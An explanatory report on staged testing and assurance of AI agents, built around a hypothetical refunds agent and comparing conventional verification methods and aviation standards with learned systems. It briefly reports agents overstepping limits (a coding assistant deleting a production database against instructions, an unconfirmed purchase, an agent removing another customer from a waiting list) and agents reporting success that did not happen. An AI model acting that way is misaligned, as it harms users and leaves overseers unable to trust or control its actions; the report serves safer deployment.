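# Testing AI agents in stages, from the sandbox to live use

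## What is being tested, and in which stages

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. On its own, a language model takes in and produces text. With tools such as a database search, a payment service or an email account, it can look things up, change records and spend money, over as many steps as the work needs. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions, memory and tools, and carries out the tool calls that the model writes. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, do research and operate office programs.

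An agent that goes wrong may take a wrong action, not just write a wrong sentence as a chatbot would. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Internal assessments had rated these agents as capable.

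Organisations can limit such damage by testing an agent in stages. The agent first works where its actions cannot affect anyone, then processes real requests without its actions taking effect, and only then takes on live work, gradually. To move from one stage to the next, it must pass a gate, which is a set of conditions the organisation fixes in advance. The aim is assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that the agent meets a stated requirement in a stated use.

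### The loop, with an example

A hypothetical online shop receives 20,000 refund requests a day and wants an agent to handle them. The agent can look up orders, check a customer's identity, pay refunds of up to 100 dollars and pass cases to staff. Ordinary code in the payment tool enforces the 100-dollar cap by rejecting any larger sum, whatever the model writes. A rule enforced this way is a hard limit.

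A customer writes that a 40-dollar kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The harness gives the model the shop's instructions, the refund policy, the customer's message and a list of tools. The model works out the goal and a plan (find the order, check identity, check the policy, pay). It then writes a tool call, which is a short structured text with the name of the lookup tool and the order number. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. Suppose the order contains two kettles. The plan no longer fits, so the model revises it and asks the customer which one is cracked. Once she answers, the agent checks her identity, refunds the money, sends a confirmation and stops.

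Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, whose own running example is also a support agent with a refund tool, describe one round of this loop as a chain:

state → model output → action → observation → new state

The state holds the goal, the conversation so far, memory, the available tools and the condition of the outside world, such as the order database and the clock. The harness passes part of this state to the model, which produces text. The harness parses the text into an action, and the outside world returns an observation, which is added to the state for the next round.

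Because each round builds on the one before, an early mistake can spread. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on with no sign of trouble. If the refunds agent picks the wrong order in its second step, it may do everything afterwards correctly and still refund the wrong purchase.

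### The vocabulary of a test

This report takes its basic terms from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A task is one test case with a defined starting state and defined success conditions. For the shop, the starting state might be a test database with one delivered kettle and a simulated customer with the right identity details. Success might mean that the database records exactly one refund of 40 dollars, that the identity check came before the refund, and that nothing else changed.

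A trial is one attempt by the agent at one task. The transcript is the full record of the trial: messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, which may differ from what the agent says it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. The refunds agent might likewise tell a customer that her money is on its way when no payment has been made, or might pay her twice and report only one payment.

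A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether all or part of a trial succeeded. It often needs both the transcript and the outcome. For example, if an agent skips an identity check but pays the right amount, the database will look correct and only the transcript will show the mistake.

### A score belongs to a model and a harness

Every trial of an agent tests the model and its harness together, even when it is described as a test of the model. The harness can greatly affect the score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the same model two scores on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

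Those headline figures come from different settings for reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it acts. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the gap hardly shrinks. With both at low effort, they were 17.5% and 98.0%. The choice of harness made more difference than reasoning effort did.

The two harnesses differ mostly in memory. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model build on its earlier work by keeping its hidden reasoning between requests and using compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

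OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model two months earlier. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness discarded the private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra are consistent with its result.

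The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it puts every company's model under the same conditions, and now publishes both results. The shop needs to know how a particular model performs with the shop's own instructions, tools and memory settings, which no public benchmark measures. Because performance depends on the harness, even a small change to it can produce what is, for testing purposes, a new agent. If an engineer shortens the conversation memory to save money, the agent could lose the result of an identity check during a long conversation, and no one could tell from the old test results.

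### Why the same request can end differently

Run the refunds agent twice on the same message and it may do two different things. Part of the reason lies in how a language model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the top scorer. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

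pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which each possible next step counts as a single token:

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

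The scores are invented, but the mechanism is real. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order is by far the most likely first step, but about one run in fifty begins with a denial. At 20,000 requests a day, that would be about 380 customers. Once one token differs, the model writes everything after it from a different text, and a different tool call returns a different result.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the model then always takes the top-scoring token, but it doesn't make a hosted model repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,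 New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one ranks higher. The answer therefore depends partly on how busy the server is, which customers can't see or control.

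With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers came out the same. But it was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a run took 42 seconds instead of 26. A shop that rents its model from a provider usually cannot choose this software itself. Variation between runs also affects regression suites, which are sets of tasks the agent already handles that a team reruns after every change to detect a loss of performance. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that these suites often rest on the assumption that temperature zero gives repeatable results.

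Other variation comes from outside the model. The order database may show a parcel as in transit at nine o'clock and as delivered five minutes later. A lookup can time out, and the harness may then retry or take another route. A search of the shop's policies may return a different passage than it did yesterday. Customers word the same request in different ways, leave out the order number, or change their story halfway through. Rabanser and colleagues treat sensitivity to such things as a property to measure in its own right. Their examples are mundane: an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", or one that has trouble when a database returns its columns in another order.

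Much of this variation is harmless, such as two polite confirmations in different words, but it matters whether the agent pays or refuses. To trace a fault, Hydari and Iqbal recommend holding as much constant as possible by using recorded tool results and a fixed random seed. This kind of replay helps engineers find out why something happened, but to estimate how often it will happen in live use, they need repeated trials under realistic variation.

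Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of trials that succeed. An agent that succeeds in five trials out of ten scores 0, and one that succeeds in nine scores 0.64. An agent that succeeds in all ten scores 1, but so does one that fails all ten, because the measure captures only whether the result is predictable. A stricter measure for customer-facing work is pass^k, the chance that all of k trials succeed. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability, which includes consistency, had improved much less than accuracy. Their comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since, but a rising average score is still not evidence that an agent has become more consistent.

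### The stages

A conventional rule-based program normally gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can specify and sometimes prove a good deal about it before release. With an agent, more of the evidence has to come from watching it work, so testers must decide where to watch it and who bears the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which reached version 1.5 in May. The framework's first version already recommended testing accuracy, policy adherence and tool use before deployment, then rolling agents out gradually, because no one can anticipate every risk.

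For the refunds agent the path has five stages.

| Stage | What is real | What a failure costs | What it can reveal that the stage before could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The model and the harness; customers, orders and payments are simulations | Computing and staff time | As the starting point: whether the agent can do the work at all, including in rare or dangerous situations that the testers create on purpose |
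| Replay and shadow running | Customers' requests and order data; the agent's actions have no effect | Staff time, plus a privacy risk from handling customer data | Requests that no tester thought of, and cases where the agent and the staff disagree |
| Human approval of each action | Customers, orders and payments; a person approves or rejects every action | Delay, and a wrong action whenever the reviewer misses a mistake | How customers react to the agent, and what the tools return after a real action |
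| Gradual release | Everything, for a small share of requests | Real money and real customers, up to the size of the share | How the agent does without a reviewer, and failures too rare for the earlier stages |
| Full use | Everything, for all 20,000 requests a day | The same harm at full volume | Very rare failures, overload, and changes over months in customers, fraud and products |

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's actions cannot affect real systems or people. Replay gives the agent recorded cases. Shadow running gives it live requests, and the harness records the actions the agent would have taken without carrying them out.

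Later stages find faults that earlier ones miss because the agent handles more requests. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly pays a refund in one request out of a thousand. A sandbox run of a few hundred trials may well contain no such case. At a 1% release, the agent handles 200 requests a day, so the fault turns up about once every five days. In full use, it turns up 20 times a day and, with the cap in place, costs the shop at most 2,000 dollars a day.

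In the cost column, monetary losses are easier to deal with, because the shop can absorb a wrong refund or try to recover it. Other actions cannot be reversed. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its own user what they had asked for. The user had not approved the step, and the agent could not undo it. Actions like this should stay under human approval for longer than a 40-dollar refund, even when the same agent handles both. Huo and colleagues therefore ask organisations to determine before deployment which of an agent's decisions a person will review in advance, which a person will review afterwards, and which the agent will take alone.

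If the shop replaces the model behind the agent, or changes the harness in a way that affects the model's input, the existing evidence applies only to the old agent, and the new one starts again in the sandbox. The second pass can be quicker because the tasks, graders and recorded cases already exist.

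## How assurance differs between rule-based software and learned agents

If the shop used an ordinary refund program instead of an agent, customers would fill in a form and the program would apply rules its programmers had written. Engineers have strong methods for gaining confidence in such programs, and they apply the strictest ones where a fault could kill people, as in aircraft. Some of these methods also work on an agent, some work less well, and a few don't work at all.

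### Requirements, tests and coverage

Assurance of rule-based software begins with written requirements. The shop might require its software to pay the customer if she has confirmed her identity and the goods arrived damaged or not at all. Testers write tests for each requirement and record which tests cover it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, commercial aviation developers must connect what the software does to documented requirements and show through testing that it meets each one. Engineers also check how the software handles failed equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data.

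A passed test shows that the program gave the right result in one case. Engineers measure code coverage to find out how much of the program the tests have run. The simplest measure counts the lines that have run at least once. The most critical software in commercial aircraft must meet a much stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, make every condition and every decision both true and false at least once, and show that each condition can change the result of its decision on its own.

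The shop's requirement contains one decision with three conditions:

pay if (damaged or lost) and identity confirmed

A tester might try one request in which all three conditions are true and one in which all three are false. Every condition, and the decision itself, has then come out both ways. But if a programmer typed "or" where "and" belongs, the program would pass both tests, and would also pay a stranger who reports a damaged parcel without confirming who he is. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

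| Damaged | Lost | Identity confirmed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Pay |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |

The top two rows differ only in the damage, and their results differ. The same is true of the middle two rows for a lost parcel, and of the top and bottom rows for the identity check. The faulty program would pay in all four cases, so it would fail the two tests where payment should be refused.

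LDRA, which makes testing tools, notes that modified condition/decision coverage needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 20 conditions, that can mean 21 tests instead of about a million. Even so, many developers in the industry believe the requirement is difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant, according to a survey reported in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* by Hayhurst and Veerhusen.

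Full coverage still cannot show that code is missing. If the shop forgot to require that each order gets at most one refund, the program has no line enforcing that limit, and customers can collect twice even when the tests cover every line.

### Static analysis, model checking and proof

Engineers can also study a program without running it. A static analysis tool searches the source code for particular kinds of fault, such as a division by zero or a route to the payment step that skips the identity check. If the tool checks every route and raises an alarm whenever it can't rule out a fault, then no alarm means no fault of that kind. Such a tool also raises false alarms over correct code, and many everyday tools give up the guarantee to reduce them. Static analysis can't detect whether the refund policy itself is bad.

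Model checking starts from a description of the system as a set of states and the moves between them. (This description is the "model", which is unrelated to language models.) The engineer adds a property, such as "no order gets two refunds", and the checker explores every state the system can reach. It either confirms the property or produces a sequence of moves that breaks it. Suppose a customer clicks the submit button twice on a refund request. If the program checks both requests before paying either, it finds no earlier refund and pays both. Testers could run the program thousands of times without hitting this timing, but a model checker would find it.

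The checker's result applies only to the engineer's description of the system. If the engineer left out what happens when a connection drops, the checker cannot find the faults that dropped connections cause. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables, and 30 yes-or-no variables allow about a billion combinations.

A mathematical proof can show that a property holds for every possible input, even when there are infinitely many. The assurance it gives depends on someone having written down the right property, and on the compiler, hardware and surrounding software working as the proof assumes.

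### Symbolic planning

The refund program follows a fixed procedure. Artificial intelligence also has an older tradition of software that works out its own plans and still comes with a guarantee. In symbolic planning, engineers describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold afterwards. A refund might look like this:

```
Action:         refund(customer, order, amount)
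Preconditions:  bought(customer, order)
                damaged(order)
                identity_confirmed(customer)
                not refunded(order)
                amount = price(order)
                amount ≤ 100
Effect:         refunded(order)
```

For the customer with the cracked kettle, the goal is refunded(order). The starting facts include the purchase, the damage and the $40 price, but no confirmed identity. The planner searches for an action that confirms the customer's identity, finds the identity check, and puts it before the refund.

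A planner is sound if every plan it produces works in the model, which means each action's preconditions hold when the action is due and the goal holds at the end. Researchers can prove soundness once for the planner's search procedure. The proof covers every plan for every order, which no number of tests could do.

But it covers them only as far as the model of the world is right. If the payment provider sends the money and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the order still counts as not refunded, so a second refund is a valid plan. Someone also has to supply the facts. When a customer writes that there is "a thin line down the side and it drips when it's hot", someone has to decide whether damaged(order) is true. The shop wants a language model largely for this step, which the planner can't do. The two can work together, for example when a validator checks a language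 model's plan against action descriptions like the one above.

### Which methods carry over to an agent

The agent's harness and tools are ordinary code, so everything described so far applies to them. The language model is a file of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. How well these methods work changes greatly once the model is included.

| Method | Applied to the agent as a whole |
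|---|---|
| Requirements traced to tests | Weakened: works for requirements that someone can state precisely |
| Tests of single cases | Weakened: each needs several trials, and a pass supports few conclusions about other cases |
| Code coverage, including MC/DC | Fails |
| Static analysis | Fails |
| Model checking and proof | Weakened: can rule out certain actions, but cannot show that the agent chooses well |
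| The guarantee of a sound planner | Fails if the language model writes the plan, though a validator can restore part of it |
| Failure analysis and reliability statistics | Carry over, with new definitions of failure, use and repair |

Some requirements for the agent are as precise as those for a program, such as "confirm identity before paying". Others can't be stated in full. For example, the shop wants the agent to accept a plausible story, question an implausible one and stay patient with an angry customer, but no document lists every case. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, raises the same problem for aircraft, where engineers may be unable to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down step by step. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a review of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that requirements received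 the smallest share of the research and testing the largest. Most of the evidence came from controlled evaluations, with less from sustained operation.

Tests are weaker evidence for learned agents because they rely on the usually unstated assumption that the software handles similar inputs the same way. A tester who checks a refund of 60 dollars can skip 61 because a line in the code compares the amount with 100 and treats both sums alike. A language model has no such line, so the agent may handle the cracked kettle correctly and still mishandle a cracked teapot, or the same kettle described in different words. A test of one message is good evidence about that message but much weaker evidence about similar ones.

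The tester may also have no single correct answer to compare with, because a request can have several acceptable replies. Huo and colleagues point to two established techniques for this problem. Property-based testing checks that a rule holds for many generated inputs, for example that no refund exceeds the price of the order. Metamorphic testing compares the results of related inputs, so a tester might change only the customer's name and check that the decision stays the same. Both let the shop try hundreds of variations with little effort, but they still cover only a sample of the possible messages.

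Code coverage doesn't show how thoroughly a language model has been tested. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and it executes nearly the same instructions whether the model approves a refund or writes a poem. A single request can therefore cover almost all of the code. No branch corresponds to "refuse a suspicious claim", so testers can't check that their tests have reached it. A static analyser can't find a route around the identity check either, because the model's behaviour is stored as numbers, not as code paths that the analyser could trace.

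Testers could measure coverage of behaviour instead, such as which tools the agent used and in what sequence. But the refunds agent has four tools, so ten calls in a row allow about a million sequences, even before counting different customer orders and refund amounts. Huo and colleagues report that no measure of this kind is widely accepted. Teams fall back on their own judgement, for example by grouping similar requests or agreeing on a tolerable number of failures.

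Engineers can still use model checking without predicting what the language model will do. They can describe the model as a component that may make any tool call at any time, then check whether any sequence of calls leads to a forbidden state. If the payment tool blocks payments until identity has been checked, the checker can confirm that nothing the model does will bypass that rule. The check does not show that the agent is useful, because an agent that refused every honest customer would also pass.

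Researchers have proved properties of some small neural networks, for example that the output stays within a safe range for all sensor readings between certain values. Such a proof requires a property that can be stated numerically, and nobody has a formula that identifies messages from customers whose goods really arrived broken. Even in aviation, where these properties are easier to state, proof has not been enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review of certification methods for machine learning, which concluded that formal verification, monitoring in operation and architectural constraints each meet only some of the objectives.

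The assurance methods that carry over best to learned agents are those that never depended on a system's internal workings. Reliability engineers, for example, list the ways a product can fail, estimate how often it does, and track whether repairs help. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts this approach to AI. Engineers may count use in tool calls instead of miles, stress the system with reworded queries instead of heat, and treat retraining or a stricter rule as a repair. The list of failures must also include those that arise from a combination of components. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed.

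### How much of the difficulty comes from randomness

People often explain the difference by saying that conventional software is deterministic and AI is not. Huo and colleagues make this distinction, as does EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group for AI in aviation. The page describes AI systems, unlike other flight software, as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

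The shop could remove the randomness by running the model at temperature zero, with the software that gave He and colleagues 1,000 identical answers, and keeping the database unchanged. One trial per task would then be enough, and engineers could reproduce every fault. But an agent that pays when a customer writes "cracked" and refuses when the customer writes "split" would still make the same mistake every time, and the shop would not know how the agent handles messages that nobody has tried. If customers used only 1,000 different words, they could form 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words. Most would be nonsense, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber any set of tests.

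A trained network can run in an aircraft with its parameters frozen and give the same output for the same input on every flight. It is still difficult to certify, and Military & Aerospace Electronics describes obstacles that include rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data. In each case, the network meets conditions that differ from its training data, and repeatable outputs do not help.

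Randomness doesn't rule out proof, either. Randomised quicksort, a well-known sorting method, picks an item at random, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, and repeats this within each part. Its steps differ from run to run, but a short proof shows that the list always ends up in order. The proof is possible because "in order" is a complete specification and the code has a structure that the proof can follow.

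Ordinary software also has to be assessed statistically, because a hidden fault causes a failure only when a customer enters an input that triggers it, and such inputs arrive at some rate. Engineers have long used reliability growth models to estimate how the failure rate falls as they repair faults. If one refund request in a thousand triggers a mistake, the shop makes about 20 mistakes a day, whether the cause is a fixed reaction to certain words or random token sampling. In both cases, the shop has to estimate the rate from a sample, and the sample needed soon becomes impractically large when the rate is very low.

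Learned agents are therefore hard to assure mainly because they lack specification and structure. Randomness adds work, because testers must repeat each task, and it makes faults harder to trace. When a trial fails, developers may not be able to tell whether the cause was a defect, chance or a change in the environment.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that asking whether two runs produce identical outputs is the wrong place to start. They ask which differences affect the next step of the process. If π(y) stands for the properties of a result y that the next step uses, two results are equivalent when

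π(y) = π(y′)

For a refund, those properties might be the order, the amount, the recipient and the completed identity check. Payments of 40 and 60 dollars count as different results, and the wording of the confirmation doesn't matter. The team sets the properties and the acceptance conditions before the run. A final check compares the result with those conditions, and the result takes effect only if it passes.

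Such structure can remove much of the variation. Mandl and colleagues describe experiments by Dhage that ran agents repeatedly on regulated tasks. Restricting the agent to fixed states, forcing its choice of tool and validating its output had mixed effects. Most configurations became fully reproducible when the harness also checked the plan's format before any tool call. But a correctly formatted plan can still refund the wrong order, and the agent may then repeat that error in every run.

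### What a hard limit can guarantee

The shop can use proof where it matters most, on the hard limits in its tools. In the payment tool, the 100-dollar cap looks like this:

```
if 0 < amount ≤ 100:  pay(order, amount)
otherwise:            reject
```

The tool calls the payment function in only one place, and the program reaches it only when the amount is at most 100 dollars. Therefore no call pays more than that, whatever text the model writes. This proof does not depend on the language model, so it still holds after the shop replaces the model, even though all the test results are then no longer valid.

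It assumes that every payment by the agent goes through this tool, that the amount is in dollars, and that nothing changes the amount between the check and the payment. It also depends on small details of the code. Many programming languages have a special value for "not a number", and checking whether that value is larger than 100 returns "false". A tool that rejects sums above 100 and pays everything else would let this value through, while the version above rejects it.

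The rule also applies to each payment separately. An agent that pays 100 dollars three times for the same order still follows the rule, so the shop also needs to limit refunds to one per order. If the tool allows only one refund per request as well, the 20,000 daily requests can cost at most 2 million dollars, and a limit on the daily total can lower that figure.

Checks in the refund tool's code can't stop every wrong refund. Suppose a customer drops a 60-dollar lamp and claims that it arrived broken. The tool receives a valid order number and a permitted amount. It can check that a customer with a confirmed identity bought the lamp, that she paid 60 dollars and that it hasn't already been refunded, and it can refuse a request that fails any of these checks. But no database records who broke the lamp. Lowering the cap to 50 dollars would block this refund along with every honest claim for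 a 60-dollar lamp. Whether the agent judges such claims well enough has to be tested.

Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority as tightly as an untrusted account's. Mandl and colleagues note that a check at the end of a process comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. A shop can discard a draft reply that fails a check, but it may never recover a refund, so any limit on refunds should apply before payment.

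### Standards for learned components in 2026

Aviation has gone furthest in trying to fit learned components into its existing rules. Its main software guidance, DO-178C, calls for written requirements and a sequence of documented phases, whereas machine learning relies on repeated rounds of training on data. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE examined this mismatch together and concluded that existing aviation standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

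The two bodies are now writing a new standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), it keeps as much of DO-178C as possible and splits the work in two. Engineers first design and validate the learned component, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will fly. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December.

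The European regulator, EASA, is also still writing its rules for AI. It published its first proposal in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The first covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Even the draft rules therefore don't cover an agent built on a language model.

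In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The project behind it also assessed run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted component monitors the learned one and takes over when it leaves safe bounds. This resembles the payment tool's cap, except that an aircraft cannot just reject an action and wait, because it needs a safe alternative immediately.

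Other industries make similar assumptions. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) observe in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that the railway standard EN 50126-1 and the industrial security standard IEC 62443 largely rely on deterministic behaviour, static code reviews and predefined test coverage. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

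More general documents already apply to any organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST dates from January 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 from December 2023. Both cover how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it handles changes. A shop could follow either and still not know how often its agent refunds the wrong order. NIST has since begun to address measurement more directly. Pan and colleagues describe an initial public draft from 2026 that covers setting objectives, building evaluations for a particular context, making measurements and questioning the resulting evidence.

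AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assurance for machine learning in autonomous systems, is closer to the shop's needs. It helps developers build a written safety argument that links each claim about a learned component to its evidence. Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for reliability, covering the conditions of use, the measurements and the events that require new measurements. For the shop, those events would include a new model, a revised refund policy and a change to the payment tool.

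## Setting requirements and the conditions for moving to the next stage

The shop wants its agent to settle refund requests quickly and fairly, but a grader can't check that goal until the shop turns it into statements that a test can confirm or refute. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. Without these, someone who hears that an agent is "99% reliable" doesn't know what counted as a failure, which requests the agent handled, or how anyone checked.

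### What the agent may do and what can go wrong

An organization starts by writing down what the agent is permitted to do. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) divides this description into five parts: the permitted actions, the subject areas, the rules that must hold on every run, the outside regulations, and the agent's degree of independence. The paper's example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a suspicious transaction, file a report or pass the case on, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer that the bank has reported them.

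The refunds agent's tools already limit it to a few actions. The shop also requires the agent to deal only with refunds, so it refers a customer who threatens to sue to a person. The agent must confirm a customer's identity before it discusses an order, not only before it pays a refund.

Engineers then list the ways the agent can fail, using failure mode and effects analysis. For each failure, they write down the likely cause, how someone would notice it, and what could prevent it or limit the damage. For example, the agent might reveal another customer's order because its lookup tool returns every order sent to one address, including a flatmate's. A reviewer could notice an unfamiliar name in the reply. To prevent the failure, engineers can make the tool return only the orders of the customer whose identity the agent has confirmed.

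Pan and colleagues want the list to include both wrong results and unacceptable methods, such as paying the right customer without checking her identity. They also count an agent as successful when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. The shop should not penalise that caution, but it still needs a minimum completion rate, because an agent that passed every case to staff would be safe but do no useful work.

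| Failure | Severity | Can the shop undo it? | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not complete a request, for any reason | Minor | Yes, at the cost of staff time | At most 1 in 10 |
| Refuses a valid claim | Moderate | Usually, if the customer complains | Below 1 in 100 |
| Pays a wrong refund | Serious | Sometimes | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Discloses another customer's data | Critical | No | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

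These entries need definitions too. The agent completes a request if it reaches the right decision and carries it out without help from staff. To meet the 90% requirement, it must do this for 18,000 requests a day. A refund is wrong if it goes to the wrong person or order, has the wrong amount, or pays a claim that a careful employee with the same information would have refused. A refund paid because of a lie that nobody could have detected therefore doesn't count as wrong.

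### Where the tolerable rates come from

If a failure has a price, the shop can calculate the rate it can afford. Let B be the loss it will accept per day, N the number of requests and c the highest cost of one failure. The tolerable rate is then

r = B / (N × c)

With a budget of 2,000 dollars, 20,000 requests and a cap of 100 dollars, r is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. This assumes mistakes occur at a steady rate. But a fraudster who finds a story that works will reuse it and share it, so the shop should keep the limit on the daily total and run separate tests with dishonest customers.

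The formula doesn't work for disclosures, because the shop cannot put a sensible price on them. If the agent gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner, no payment will repair the harm. The shop would like to require that disclosures never happen, but no number of trials can demonstrate that. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the agent would disclose someone's data about seven times a year, and tests alone could hardly confirm a rate that low. The shop therefore relies mainly on the restriction in the lookup tool, and treats any disclosure in a test as a reason to stop.

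### Why a good average cannot make up for a severe failure

Suppose the shop compares two agents by averaging their completion rate and the share of requests in which they protect customers' data. The first completes 92% of requests and never discloses data, so its average is 96%. The second completes 97% but discloses data in one request out of a thousand, so its average is about 98.5%. The second agent scores higher even though it exposes the data of 20 customers a day.

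Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average. They treat safety as a separate constraint, so gains elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it.

Even a score for safety alone can hide the worst cases. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score as 1 minus the rate of violations times their average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1. One high-severity violation per 1,000 tasks therefore gives the same score, 0.999, as four low-severity ones. The shop should count critical failures separately.

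Tuan and Sanyal describe running an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank, without letting its decisions take effect. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank, not its software supplier, is legally liable for a missed match, and the correct cases would not have reduced that liability.

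### Why requirements rise with autonomy

Human reviewers stop some of an agent's mistakes before they reach a customer. If the agent proposes a wrong refund on 1 request in 100 and reviewers catch 90% of these errors, the shop pays a wrong refund on 1 request in 1,000. Without reviewers, the agent would have to make a tenth as many errors to get the same result. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the shop pays a wrong refund on 1 request in 200, so it has to measure what share they catch.

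Rabanser and colleagues make this distinction between assistance and automation. They argue that human review has helped coding assistants spread despite their imperfect reliability. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. For the shop, a 90% completion rate is therefore acceptable only if the agent passes almost all of the remaining requests to staff.

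Tuan and Sanyal divide autonomy into four levels. An agent may suggest actions, propose a plan for approval, act within limits and ask when unsure, or act alone and report afterwards. They require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each successive level. They present this as a design rule, not an experimental finding, and leave each organisation to set the number of scenarios and the pass mark.

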